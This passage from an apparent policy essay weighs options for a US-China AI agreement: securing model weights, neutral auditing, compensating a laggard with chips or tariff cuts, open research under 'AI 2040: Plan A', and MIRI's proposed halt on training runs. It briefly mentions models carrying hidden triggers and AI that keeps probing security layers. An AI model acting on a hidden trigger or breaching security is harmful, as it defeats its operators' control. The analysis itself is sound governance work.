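The standard would also become harder to meet. RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, and AI may be making small groups of attackers more capable. Lohn warns that computer security relies on many imperfect layers, which may not hold against an AI that keeps probing until it finds a way through all of them. He considers this risk more hypothetical than realised so far. If it grows, developers will need measures now associated with SL4 to stop a well-resourced terrorist group, and those measures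 will also shut out more state spies. An agreement could specify a fixed list of measures, which would protect the laggard's espionage but gradually stop working against terrorists. It could instead specify the type of attacker and let the list grow. That would serve the agreement's purpose better, but the laggard should expect to lose more of its espionage access each year.

Checking whether a site meets a required level of security is harder than checking whether a law exists. An inspector who confirms that a site has strong defences also learns where they are weak, so neither government would let the other's inspectors in. The two governments could agree on auditors from neutral countries who report only whether a site passes. Imperfect checking would still do less damage than it would under a no-theft pledge, because a laggard that cheated would mostly expose its own models.

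### Paying with a share of the benefits

A leader could offer a laggard benefits in return for accepting limits it would otherwise refuse. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefit that countries could share, which are resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and a share of the money made from AI. One reason to offer these is to encourage other countries to cooperate on governing AI. The benefits are meant largely for poorer countries, but they could in theory be offered to China too.

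It is hard to find something that China wants and the United States can safely give. Access to American models may be worth little to China. According to Lohn, Beijing blocks American AI services and seems to fear depending on technology that a rival could cut off. It also worries that a model could carry its designers' views or respond to hidden triggers. The same fears make stolen weights somewhat less attractive, though an intelligence service could test a copy before relying on it.

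Computing power seems a more promising offer, since China asked for looser export controls in 2015 and 2024. However, Lohn reports that by April 2026 China had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had begun to let it buy, apparently because it wanted to build up its own chip industry. China might still value a promise of future supply, or access to more advanced chips.

The main objection is that compensating China could strengthen it more than theft did. A shipment of chips would help China train successive models, whereas a stolen model goes out of date in months. Hosted access is safer because Washington can withdraw it, but Chinese companies could use it to distill the models more easily, which would undo part of the benefit of securing the weights.

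The leader could compensate the laggard with something that has little to do with AI, as the rich countries did for TRIPS. Washington and Beijing are already discussing tariffs alongside AI, so the leader in the earlier example could cover a $1.7 billion shortfall by lowering tariffs on furniture. It could raise them again if China failed to secure its weights, so the concession would also help enforce the agreement. After 2018, China has reason to fear that Washington would raise them for unrelated reasons, and it would need some assurance against that.

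### Sharing the methods and guarding the models

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. A critic who discussed the plan with its writers quotes it as requiring research ideas to be "totally transparent to the public".

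Under such a rule, a laggard would give up its own secret methods but receive the leader's, which are presumably better. In the earlier illustration, theft supplied a tenth of what the laggard learns from the leader, distillation four tenths, and published research and other channels the rest. If openness doubled that last part and hardening ended all theft, the laggard would learn 1.4 times as much as before. Its lag would shrink from seven months to five by Gan's constant-speed formula.

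The announcement of Plan A contains no rule about securing weights, and the argument over publication is about ideas, not weights. But open research and secure weights could be compatible, because terrorists mostly lack the chips and engineers to use a training method. The leader could therefore share knowledge that only states can use with the laggard, while securing the finished models that terrorists could use.

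The critic objects that this combination would fail if someone published a method efficient enough to build a very powerful AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would no longer prevent anyone from using the method, and hardening wouldn't help because terrorists could train the model themselves. The critic would rather allow only researchers with security clearances to know the most advanced methods, and have the United States and China each place officials in the other's laboratories.

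Defenders of the plan reply that it includes serious attempts to slow the improvement of methods. They also argue that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant in the discussion points out that under the critic's alternative, both governments would know the efficient method and either could use it in a secret project. Even the critic concedes that foreign powers would invest more in their own research if Washington kept its methods from them.

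Which side is right depends largely on how much computing power future methods will need. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips, the leader gives up fairly little by publishing methods to persuade a laggard to join. If training no longer takes that many, the leader can't take the methods back. Researchers could also publish their lesser ideas and hide the best ones, and inspectors would find a secret idea much harder to detect than a secret data centre.

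### Stopping at the frontier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both leader and laggard stop advancing toward superintelligence. The draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so China couldn't legally have trained it under these limits. The agreement would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

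A laggard would receive more under these terms than under any of the others, because the leader would stop pulling away. China and the United States would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, whichever was ahead. In return, the laggard would give up trying to catch up by building better models. Existing models would stay in use, so the leader might keep its advantage in those throughout the halt.

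The agreement would rely on its members locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and monitoring how owners use them. Checking chips is more promising than trying to verify that spies have stopped stealing, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Interviews, whistleblowers and inspections would help enforce the limits on research.

The strongest American objection is that the agreement would end the United States' lead and let foreign inspectors learn its secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead and might expose secrets, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this, and that a race is more dangerous. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They admit that the political will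 for an agreement doesn't yet exist. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, has much less reason to accept the bargain. Chinese officials in Geneva apparently considered such dangers academic.

The main components in their overview are limits on training and research, control of chips, and measures to stop AI development spreading to other countries. Securing the weights of existing models isn't among them, though a halt would make it more important. By the earlier calculation, a stolen model that starts seven months ahead is worth a total of 24.5 units before it goes out of date. If nobody could build a better model for two years, it would stay seven months ahead and be worth 7 × 24 = 168 units over that time, almost seven times as much.

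A halt in training would also make hardening more useful against terrorists. No developer could train an open-weight model to match a dangerous closed one, so the closed model's abilities could stay out of terrorists' reach for years instead of months, provided nobody published its weights. An agreement to stop training would therefore need its own rules on hardening and on publishing weights. A laggard would have more to gain from those rules, but also more to give up by accepting them.
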